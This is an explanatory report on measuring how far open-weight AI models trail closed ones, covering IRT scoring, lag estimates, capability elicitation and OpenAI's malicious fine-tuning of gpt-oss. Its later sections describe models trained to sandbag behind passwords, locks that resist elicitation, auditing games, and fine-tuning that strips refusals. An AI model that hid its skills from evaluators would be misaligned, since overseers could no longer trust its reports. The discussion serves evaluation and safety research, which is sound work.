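To reduce many scores to one number, CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the one-parameter version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Ability equal to difficulty gives a 50% chance. CAISI fitted values of θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some of them older tests that don't appear in the table above.

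The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. IRT can therefore compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took more than one of the tests. It can also estimate missing scores, which is how CAISI arrived at DeepSeek V4's 32% on the hacking puzzles.

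CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. (Chess ratings use the same scale, and CAISI borrows their name, Elo.) DeepSeek V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1260, so the ratio of their odds is

10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1. DeepSeek V4's odds are then 1/14, which is a 7% chance. The same 460 points look very different on easier or harder tasks:

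| GPT-5.5's chance on a task | DeepSeek V4's chance |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

Small differences near the top of a test can conceal large differences in ability. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, makes the same point about nearly saturated cyber benchmarks. Harder tests make these differences easier to see. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3's Terminal-Bench scores as 88.2 on version 2.1 and 28.3 on version 3.0, so the newer version leaves far more room for a better model to score higher.

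The 7% applies to a single task, not to a whole benchmark. If GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance on half the tasks in a test and a 10% chance on the rest, it scores 50%. DeepSeek V4 scores about 20%, the average of 39% and 0.8%. The odds calculated from those totals differ by a factor of only 4, although the odds on every task differ by a factor of 14. This helps explain why none of the published percentages seems to show a gap as wide as 460 points. On PortBench, for example, the odds differ by a factor of 4.5.

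CAISI's stated uncertainty is ±28 points for each of the two models. If the errors are independent, the factor of 14 could range from about 11 to 18. That range accounts for the limited number of tasks, but it still depends on the statistical model's main assumption, that ability is a single quantity. Opus 4.6 has 999 points, 199 more than DeepSeek V4. On problems that Opus 4.6 solves 92% of the time, as it did on OTIS-AIME, the formula gives DeepSeek V4 about a 79% chance, but DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on that test. DeepSeek V4 is ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and well behind it in hacking, which a single number can't show, so the level is best read alongside the separate scores.

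### How much depends on CAISI's choices

CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Someone who wants a model for office work or programming might object that competition mathematics shouldn't count as much as software engineering. The weighting also makes a test count for more when its domain has few tests. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test in the table, so it makes up a fifth of the average of the nine scores, compared with a fifteenth for each mathematics test.

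A rough calculation suggests that the weighting affects the size of the gap but not which model leads. With domains weighted equally, DeepSeek V4 averages 63.1% and Opus 4.6 averages 70.7%. With the nine tests weighted equally, the averages are 72.1% and 76.9%, which shrinks DeepSeek V4's deficit from 7.7 points to 4.8. Weighting domains equally is a defensible default, since weighting tests equally favors whichever subject has the most benchmarks. CAISI could still publish the level under two or three other weightings.

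Private tests are harder to defend to a sceptic. Outsiders can't check PortBench for mistakes or for tasks that happen to suit American models, and CAISI is a US government body comparing American models with Chinese ones. CAISI can fairly answer that publishing the questions would contaminate them. The results from ARC-AGI-2, which a separate foundation runs, and from the public hacking puzzles also support the same conclusion. A good compromise would be to let an outside body such as AISI inspect the private tasks and rerun a sample.

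The way CAISI chose a US model for its cost comparison may have skewed the result. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. It excluded US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Matching models by ability is sensible, and GPT-5.4 mini's 749 points are close to DeepSeek V4's 800. But CAISI's results suggest that public benchmarks overstate DeepSeek V4's ability, so filtering on them may have excluded cheaper US models that would have matched it on the held-out tests. The price filter has the opposite effect, because it removes expensive models against which DeepSeek V4 would have looked cheaper.

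Which model is cheaper also depends on the kind of work. At the prices CAISI used, DeepSeek V4 costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but about a fifth as much for input the server has stored. Long agent runs mostly re-read stored text, so they will favour DeepSeek V4, but a single question about a long new document may not.

### From a level to a lag in months

The usual way to express a gap in time is to look up when closed models first reached the same level. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

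lag = D − T

where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had an equal or higher score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applies the rule to a general index from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the best one was 93 days behind. So a lag needs an end date as well as a start date.

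The rule is sensitive to small score differences when the frontier stops advancing for a while. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 149.7 in November, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 five days later. If these were the only closed models, the rule would match an open-weight model scoring 149.9 to August's frontier and one scoring 150.1 to November's. That 0.2-point difference is far smaller than the measurement error, but it would change the lag by three months.

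CAISI reduces this problem by fitting straight lines to the record-setting models from each country and measuring the typical distance between the lines. Its eight-month figure describes both that distance and DeepSeek V4's own position. The lines average out pauses, but they assume steady progress. They also compare the United States with China, which is no longer quite the same as comparing closed models with open ones. Raschka lists an American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, as 175 days behind when it was released.

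The main estimates from 2026 are as follows. Release dates supply the lag where CAISI names only the matching model.

| Source and date | Area | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June | general | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July | general | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
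| CAISI, July | cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| AISI, July | cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July | cyber, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | cyber | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 64 days |

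CAISI and AISI used different cyber tests but matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model, so the four-month estimate for short cyber tasks is one of the firmer figures here. The estimates for GLM-5.2's general capability are much further apart, at 3.4 and about 6 months, because the Artificial Analysis index and CAISI's suite contain different tests.

AISI's published range of 4–7 months comes from its two GLM-5.2 results. For the short tasks, it gave each model five attempts at 70 problems across four levels of difficulty, from 18 that suit a technical non-expert to 8 that need an expert with at least ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels. AISI puts less trust in the simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", because it has fewer of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was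 7 months older and not a leading cyber model even at release. It therefore lagged by more than 7 months on that test, which is outside the published range.

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 gave lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap on cyber seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's general index shows no such narrowing. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a lag of four months for the period since January 2026.

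Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* takes its headline figure from GLM-5.3. The figure is higher than AISI's mostly because it uses a later end date. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). Mantell and Stewart count from those models to late October. Counting to August, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, gives roughly four to five months. CAISI put the lag at around four months, AsiaOne reports, in an assessment that Fasano and colleagues date to 17 September. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

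Kimi K3's cyber level is less certain than any of these. UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider confidence interval because they estimated its level from ExploitBench alone, while the other models had results from more tasks in more areas of hacking. The wider interval can account for having only 41 tasks, but not for the areas ExploitBench leaves out, such as web attacks and cryptography. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at exploiting browser flaws, its estimated level will be wrong by an amount we can't calculate from this test. The detailed results do support the finding that it trails the leaders, since it never gained full control of the program, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Raschka puts its lag in general ability at 95 days, while Mowshowitz puts it at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

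AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the 4–7 month gap on cyber has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, and it matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. The lag is therefore about five months, more than twice the 64-day lag Raschka gives for the same model on a general index. Open-weight models seem to be further behind on long attacks than on the mix of tasks in a general index, as GLM-5.2's results also suggest.

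All these lags are measured from the dates when companies released their closed models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is wider. The amount of progress in a month also varies. On CAISI's scale, the frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months or so between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or some 55 points a month. At that pace, the sampling error in DeepSeek V4's level equals about two weeks of progress, far less than the effect of choosing different tests. If the frontier moves faster, the same lag in months means a larger difference in what models can do. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier open-weight models at a time when "the months are denser". Evaluators should therefore publish the gap in points alongside the gap in months.

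## Finding capability that default testing misses

The estimated lags depend on test scores, most of which come from ordinary set-ups. A model that fails a task may still have the skill, and testers can't rule that out however many prompts and tools they try, because an untried set-up might succeed. Without knowing an ordinary model's true ceiling, they can't say how much of its elicitation gap a given method has closed.

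*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt that doesn't supply the skill would make it do well. For example, if the task is translating single French words, the prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

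Few natural cases of hidden capability are known, so researchers create their own. They train a model to hide a skill, confirm that the skill is still there, and see whether someone without the key can recover it. Because they know the ceiling, they can score each method:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked and 70% when unlocked, a method that raises the locked score to 60% has recovered 80% of the hidden skill.

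### Models that need a password

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They did this for programming, competition mathematics, explanations of faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They then tried to recover the skills without the password.

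A little training usually recovered most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough, while MMLU took a few hundred examples. The explanations of faulty code stayed below the unlocked level, probably because the model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own unlocked level, however many examples they trained on.

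The experiment provides little evidence about prompting. The MMLU models stayed locked even when the prompt included a correctly answered question, but their training had included such prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts, and they consider their models a poor test of prompting.

They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining faulty code. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one and produced too few correct solutions to learn from. A model that gets 5% of its answers right will produce about 32 correct ones in 640 attempts, but one that gets one in 10,000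 right will produce none in most rounds. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can also fail to recover a planted skill that training on good examples recovers quickly.

Skills that a model learned to hide early in training may be harder to recover. In a toy experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock models locked from the start of training as models locked afterwards.

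### Comparing recovery methods

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of recovering hidden skills from password-locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both do this, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering failed. This method adds a fixed amount to some of the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it runs, without changing the weights file.

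Le and colleagues got much better results by setting those numbers to a target instead of adding to them. They recorded the model's internal state on about 40 questions, with and without the password, and found the direction v in which the two sets of states differed most clearly on average. If h is the internal state and t is its usual position along v when the model is unlocked, the edit is

h → h − (h·v)v + tv

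The second term removes the current position along v, and the third replaces it with the unlocked one. In one small Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked one was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached about +31 and then rose sharply. A shift that doesn't reach this threshold therefore barely raises accuracy, which would explain why steering had failed.

On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered 94–101% of the hidden multiple-choice performance, and fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. Adding random noise to the model recovered at most 3%. The edit also worked on three coding models, but it recovered only 39% of the hidden coding skill in a general-purpose model.

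Under the definitions used here, the edit counts as elicitation because it doesn't change the weights file. It requires a copy of the weights, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on closed ones. It also requires examples of the model answering as well as it can. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough, and they could come from harmless school science questions even when the hidden skill was hazardous biology. A substitute that used no recordings of the unlocked model recovered only about 28% of the hidden biology and hacking knowledge. Recordings from a model prompted to answer wrongly didn't help with a model locked by fine-tuning.

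Both this edit and fine-tuning failed on a lock that Hofstätter and colleagues had strengthened with circuit-breaking, a form of training that diverts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. When Le and colleagues built their own models with this lock, the edit recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. With the password, the models still scored within 4 percentage points of the original, so the skill was intact. An evaluator who didn't know about the lock could have fine-tuned the model, seen little improvement and wrongly concluded that it lacked the skill.

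### The UK auditing games

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer might train a model to sandbag to fool evaluators, or cause sandbagging by accident with training meant to remove dangerous skills. A sufficiently capable model might also do it strategically. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise at AISI that tested whether evaluators could recognise sandbagging.

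A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two, codenamed Cedar and Oak, were versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama unless the prompt contained a trigger. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking puzzles. The other three did not sandbag. Two had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, and the third, Yew, was the small Llama padded with layers that do nothing.

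In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts and tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses. It correctly identified Oak as sandbagging, but it missed Cedar, which was also sandbagging, and wrongly accused all three honest models. Cedar had gained less from the prompts than Yew, an honest model, so a large gain did not indicate sandbagging.

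The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged Cedar but also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) likewise notes that probes vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception.

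Training worked much better. In the second phase, the blue team had 80 person-hours. It trained every model except Yew for many passes on a single transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task from the test. This raised Cedar above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking puzzles, but when researchers did so afterwards, Oak gained about 35 percentage points. One correct demonstration of the right task was enough to recover the hidden skill in both models.

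The choice of demonstration mattered, however. Training Oak on other tests barely changed its performance on the hacking puzzles. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered no capability, although it had worked in earlier studies that used examples closer to the test.

Even with training, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA-Diamond. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on tasks like those in the tests before judging dangerous capabilities. This recommendation suits open-weight models well. An honest model's improvement is a false alarm for someone looking for deception, but it still matters for estimating capability, since anyone with the weights can get the same improvement.

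These results may make training look more effective than it is. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, and a planted password is probably easier to get around than a strategy for underperforming that a model works out for itself. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their models had received special training in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover than a skill an ordinary model rarely uses.

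### What ordinary models gain without training

An ordinary model has no password, but it may still do better with worked examples, tools or a way to choose among several answers. These gains are hard to compare because they appear on different tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trained a model using an amount of computing C. An evaluator measures the model's score with some technique, then estimates C′, the computing needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

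A version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and worked examples in the prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so training compute was roughly proportional to size. Adding the examples therefore helped at least as much as increasing training compute by a factor of about 26 (175/6.7). On two other tests, it helped only as much as roughly doubling the compute.

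| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, compared with normal | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | 5–50 times | none |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on several tests | up to 10 times | none |
| A scaffold called LATS that explores several solutions | over 10 on a coding test | about 80 times | none |
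| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 200 times | a separate checking model |
| Calculator, search and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates, none on translation | no change | the model itself |

Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other papers and ran no experiments, so they have little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 on one test also doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute, because a calculator helps with only some tasks, while extra training tends to help with all of them.

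The figures are mainly of historical interest now. Developers have since trained many models to reason step by step and use tools, so the off-the-shelf score already includes most of those gains. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in newer models.

Choosing among several answers can still help, because repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one is right, but only if the method of choosing is good. For code, the program's own tests can pick out a right answer. For mathematics, a common method is to take the most frequent answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over 100 attempts will almost always be right. If it gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will usually be wrong, and more attempts will make a wrong result more likely.

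Recent gains on open-weight models vary widely. Z.ai's mathematics prompt raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5–10%, while coaching did not improve GLM-5.1's performance on ExploitBench. Converting these figures into compute-equivalent gains would require scores from similar models trained with different amounts of compute.

Default testing misses more capability in base models. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 base models to judge whether mathematical solutions were correct, whether claims were true, and which of two replies was more helpful. With a carefully written prompt but no examples, the models often did no better than guessing. They did much better with many worked examples or fine-tuning. An evaluator who used only the prompt without examples would have concluded that the models couldn't do these tasks.

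### Did training reveal the skill or teach it?

Training is useful for measurement because the evaluator doesn't have to find the right prompt. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on a few correct solutions, scores it on different tasks, then discards it. Casper and colleagues note that modification can bring out harmful capabilities "even from models that are relatively safe off the shelf".

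The result is a modified score, F. If the training only removed an obstacle, the result also shows that the skill was already in the released weights, and an untried prompt might elicit it. If the training taught the skill, the result is not evidence about the elicitation gap. Malicious fine-tuning and other large training runs can both remove obstacles and teach skills, so evaluators who want to tell which happened should keep the training small.

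The number of examples gives a rough limit on how much a model could have learned from them. An answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, so the answers to 512 MMLU questions carry at most 1,024 bits, about as much as 128 characters of plain text. That is far too little to teach law, medicine and physics, so the locked models must already have known most of the material. A long demonstration contains much more information, and sometimes one is enough to teach the whole task. In the auditing games, a single transcript brought most models close to 100% at noughts and crosses. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves.

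If training a model on one task also raises its scores on tasks it wasn't trained on, it probably already had the skills for them. After Cedar trained on one GPQA-Diamond transcript, its score on the hacking puzzles rose by 17 points, and a science answer is very unlikely to have taught it to hack. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject could unlock others, even when each had its own password. Transfer like this is useful evidence but not conclusive. The small, honest Llama gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one programming transcript, perhaps because it learned to set out its answers better. A lack of transfer isn't conclusive either, since training on other tests didn't improve Oak's hidden skill at all.

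The best check is to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If the model under test gains 30 points and the comparison model gains 10, teaching and better formatting probably account for about 10 of the 30. The comparison isn't exact, because a stronger model may learn faster from the same examples. A smaller or older model from the same family is a reasonable choice if the evaluator has good reason to believe it lacks the skill.

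Evaluators can also train a model without giving it outside information. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's own poor answers, and scores still rose slightly on two of four tasks. The answers contained no skill beyond what the models already showed, so the training presumably weakened the lock.

Wen and colleagues worked with ordinary models that had no planted lock. Their method has the model label a set of examples itself, searching for labels that are consistent with each other and that the model can predict from the rest. It then trains the model on those labels. On the tests of mathematics and truthfulness, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. Because the labels came from the model, the knowledge it showed after training was already there.

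They also checked that the method couldn't produce a skill from nothing. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no way of knowing, and asked it to choose the better of two poems. The model did no better than guessing. This is some of the clearest evidence that ordinary open-weight models can have skills they don't show, though the main tests involved judging answers, which is easier than carrying out a long task.

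All these checks need correct demonstrations or at least a way to recognise success. For a task that no available expert can do, an evaluator may have neither. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning could become unreliable when a model's hidden skills exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations.

### Choosing the best set-up on the test itself

Thorough elicitation can also make a score too high. Suppose an evaluator tries sixteen prompts on a test of 100 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly with any of the prompts. Each score will vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the sixteen scores will average about 59, although no prompt is better than any other. With fifty prompts, it will average about 61.

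The blue team in the auditing games became suspicious of Oak after prompting raised its score on 78 hacking puzzles by 8 points. Oak was sandbagging, but with so many prompts to choose from, luck alone could have produced a gain of that size. The later gain of about 35 points from training is far too large to be luck.

Training has the same problem, because the evaluator has to decide when to stop. The blue team scored each model on the test itself at several points during training and kept the best result. This will have inflated the gains of both honest and sandbagging models, and may account for part of the 10-point gains that confused the team.

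METR's remedy, scoring the chosen set-up on separate tasks, removes this bias. In the example with sixteen prompts, the winning prompt would then average 50 again. Le and colleagues did this by using training questions to choose where to edit each model and reporting results only on separate questions. This leaves fewer tasks for the final score. Splitting 100 questions in half, for example, raises the standard error from 5 points to about 7. The evaluator can recover some of the lost precision by repeating the process with the halves swapped and averaging the two results.

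Choosing the set-up on separate tasks from those used for scoring is especially important when comparing models. If an evaluator tries fifty set-ups on an open-weight model and one on a closed model, and reports the best score for each, the open-weight model could appear several points better than it is. Trying the same number on both would remove much of the bias, but using separate tasks is safer because some models' scores vary more than others'.

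### How much AISI's open-weight results may miss

AISI did no specific elicitation in its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It judges that the tests "likely slightly" underestimate both models, but it didn't measure by how much.

There is some evidence that a larger token budget wouldn't change the comparison with closed models. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks instead of 70, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. This result doesn't rule out gains from better prompts, a purpose-built scaffold or a few worked solutions. It would be worth training a copy of GLM-5.2 on solutions to a handful of the tasks and scoring it on the rest, then doing the same with an older GLM model for comparison.

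Even a large gain wouldn't necessarily change the estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, because similar work might improve the closed models by as much. The lag would shrink only if default testing missed more capability in the open-weight models than in the closed ones.

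## What further training adds

A few worked solutions can reveal a skill that a model already had. Longer training can also teach it new skills, and anyone with the weights can do as much training as they can afford. The results vary widely. OpenAI tried hard to make gpt-oss-120b better at hacking but barely changed its scores, while Z.ai more than doubled a hacking score in two months with the same base model it had used for GLM-5.2.

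### Four kinds of training, from cheap to expensive

Getting a model to stop refusing is the useful change that takes the least training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that protections added after pretraining have rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of training meant to remove them, and that several hundred steps consistently undo them. (In each step, the training software adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples.) When OpenAI removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals, the model complied with nearly every unsafe request and still did about as well on tests of general ability such as GPQA.

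Fine-tuning on a narrow subject requires relevant text or solved examples, and someone who can run standard training software. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on up to 300 million tokens of biology. Training on all 300 million takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in roughly nine hours, and a larger model would take proportionally longer. Good data may be harder to get than the chips, since choosing it can require an expert in the subject.

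Reinforcement learning needs many tasks that a program can grade, computers to run them on, and engineers who can keep the training stable. Developers train this way at a much larger scale, across many subjects at once. The technical report that Z.ai cites for its GLM-5 series has well over a hundred authors.

| Change | Data | Skill | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | a small set of examples | basic, or none for someone who downloads an altered copy | dozens to hundreds of training steps |
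| Fine-tuning on a narrow subject | up to hundreds of millions of tokens | standard training software, plus knowledge of the subject | hours on one chip for a small model, far more for a large one |
| Reinforcement learning in task environments | hundreds of tasks or more, with automatic grading | specialist engineers | up to millions of dollars |
| Post-training at a developer's scale | large collections of tasks in many subjects | a large team | rarely published, probably many millions of dollars |

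More expensive changes to a model do not always raise its score more. On a test made up of harmful requests, removing refusals can add more than all the other changes combined.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. OpenAI reports that the default model tested below its "High" level in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level in biology would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Because anyone could retrain the weights, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find the worst that outsiders could do with them, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

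The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the company's own training system. For biology, they trained it to comply with harmful requests, search the web and answer specialist questions.

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests. Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions on practical know-how. Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA asks what went wrong in 108 published laboratory procedures that contain deliberate errors, and TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that PhD scientists wrote from their own work and that are not online. The summary site Paper Notes gives these scores from OpenAI's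 charts, and the last row adds the expert scores from the study's appendix:

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before malicious fine-tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
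| Experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | – |

On Gryphon Free Response, the model's score rose from 0 to 71.5, and 62.5 of those points appeared as soon as it stopped refusing. It reached more than three times the expert score without any training in biology.

Browsing accounts for nearly all the improvement on Tacit Knowledge. Giving a model a browser counts as elicitation. The original model could already use one and didn't refuse many of these questions, so some of the 8.4 points were probably available without fine-tuning. The extra biology training added 0.3 to 4.6 points.

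On ProtocolQA, all three changes together added 1.7 points. The sampling error on 108 questions is about 4 points at this level, so the true effect could easily be zero. Wallace and colleagues had aimed some of the training at this weakness, using procedures with mistakes inserted by o3, a closed OpenAI model. The model still scored about half as high as experts. Voting among many answers didn't help on the two tests where they tried it.

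### How the altered model compared with others

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with a version of o3 that complied with harmful requests. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the two models did about equally well on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level.

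The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and differed from all three other models only within the noise on Gryphon Free Response. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It had a significant lead on TroubleshootingBench, but so did the original model.

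OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss. For the rival models, it used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past refusals. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it would if they had been fine-tuned too, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little to the existing risk. The same comparison would be a poor way to decide which open-weight model is the most dangerous after fine-tuning. OpenAI also warns that a series of models could each add little risk over the previous one and still reach a dangerous level together.

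The conclusion changed slightly between versions. The 2025 paper's abstract ends by stating that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, instead states that OpenAI believes the net new harm is limited.

### Why the hacking scores hardly moved

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from security competitions and tested it on professional-level puzzles it had not seen. Its score rose slightly but stayed within the confidence interval of the original model's score and below o3's. Without hints, every model scored 0% on five simulated networks, four of which Wallace and colleagues rated easy.

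Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped in biology but did little for hacking. The original model never refused any of the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4% of cases. Training on a stronger model's successful solutions, choosing among several possible next actions, and choosing among whole attempts each added at most four percentage points.

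Repetition could raise the score, but slowly. To predict how slowly, Wallace and colleagues changed the usual formula for repeated attempts to

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. When α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means that the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each new attempt is worth less. If α were 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. From their fitted curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code in private could afford that, but someone attacking a live network probably couldn't.

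Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for general work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further training in hacking made little difference.

They list several reasons why another team might do better. The training dataset was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the scaffolds were simple. A team could also give the model more pretraining on subjects OpenAI had filtered out. The results are good evidence of what this method adds to this model, but weaker evidence of the most a determined attacker could achieve.

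### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to check the method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company acted on 11. METR published its own, more informative account in October 2025.

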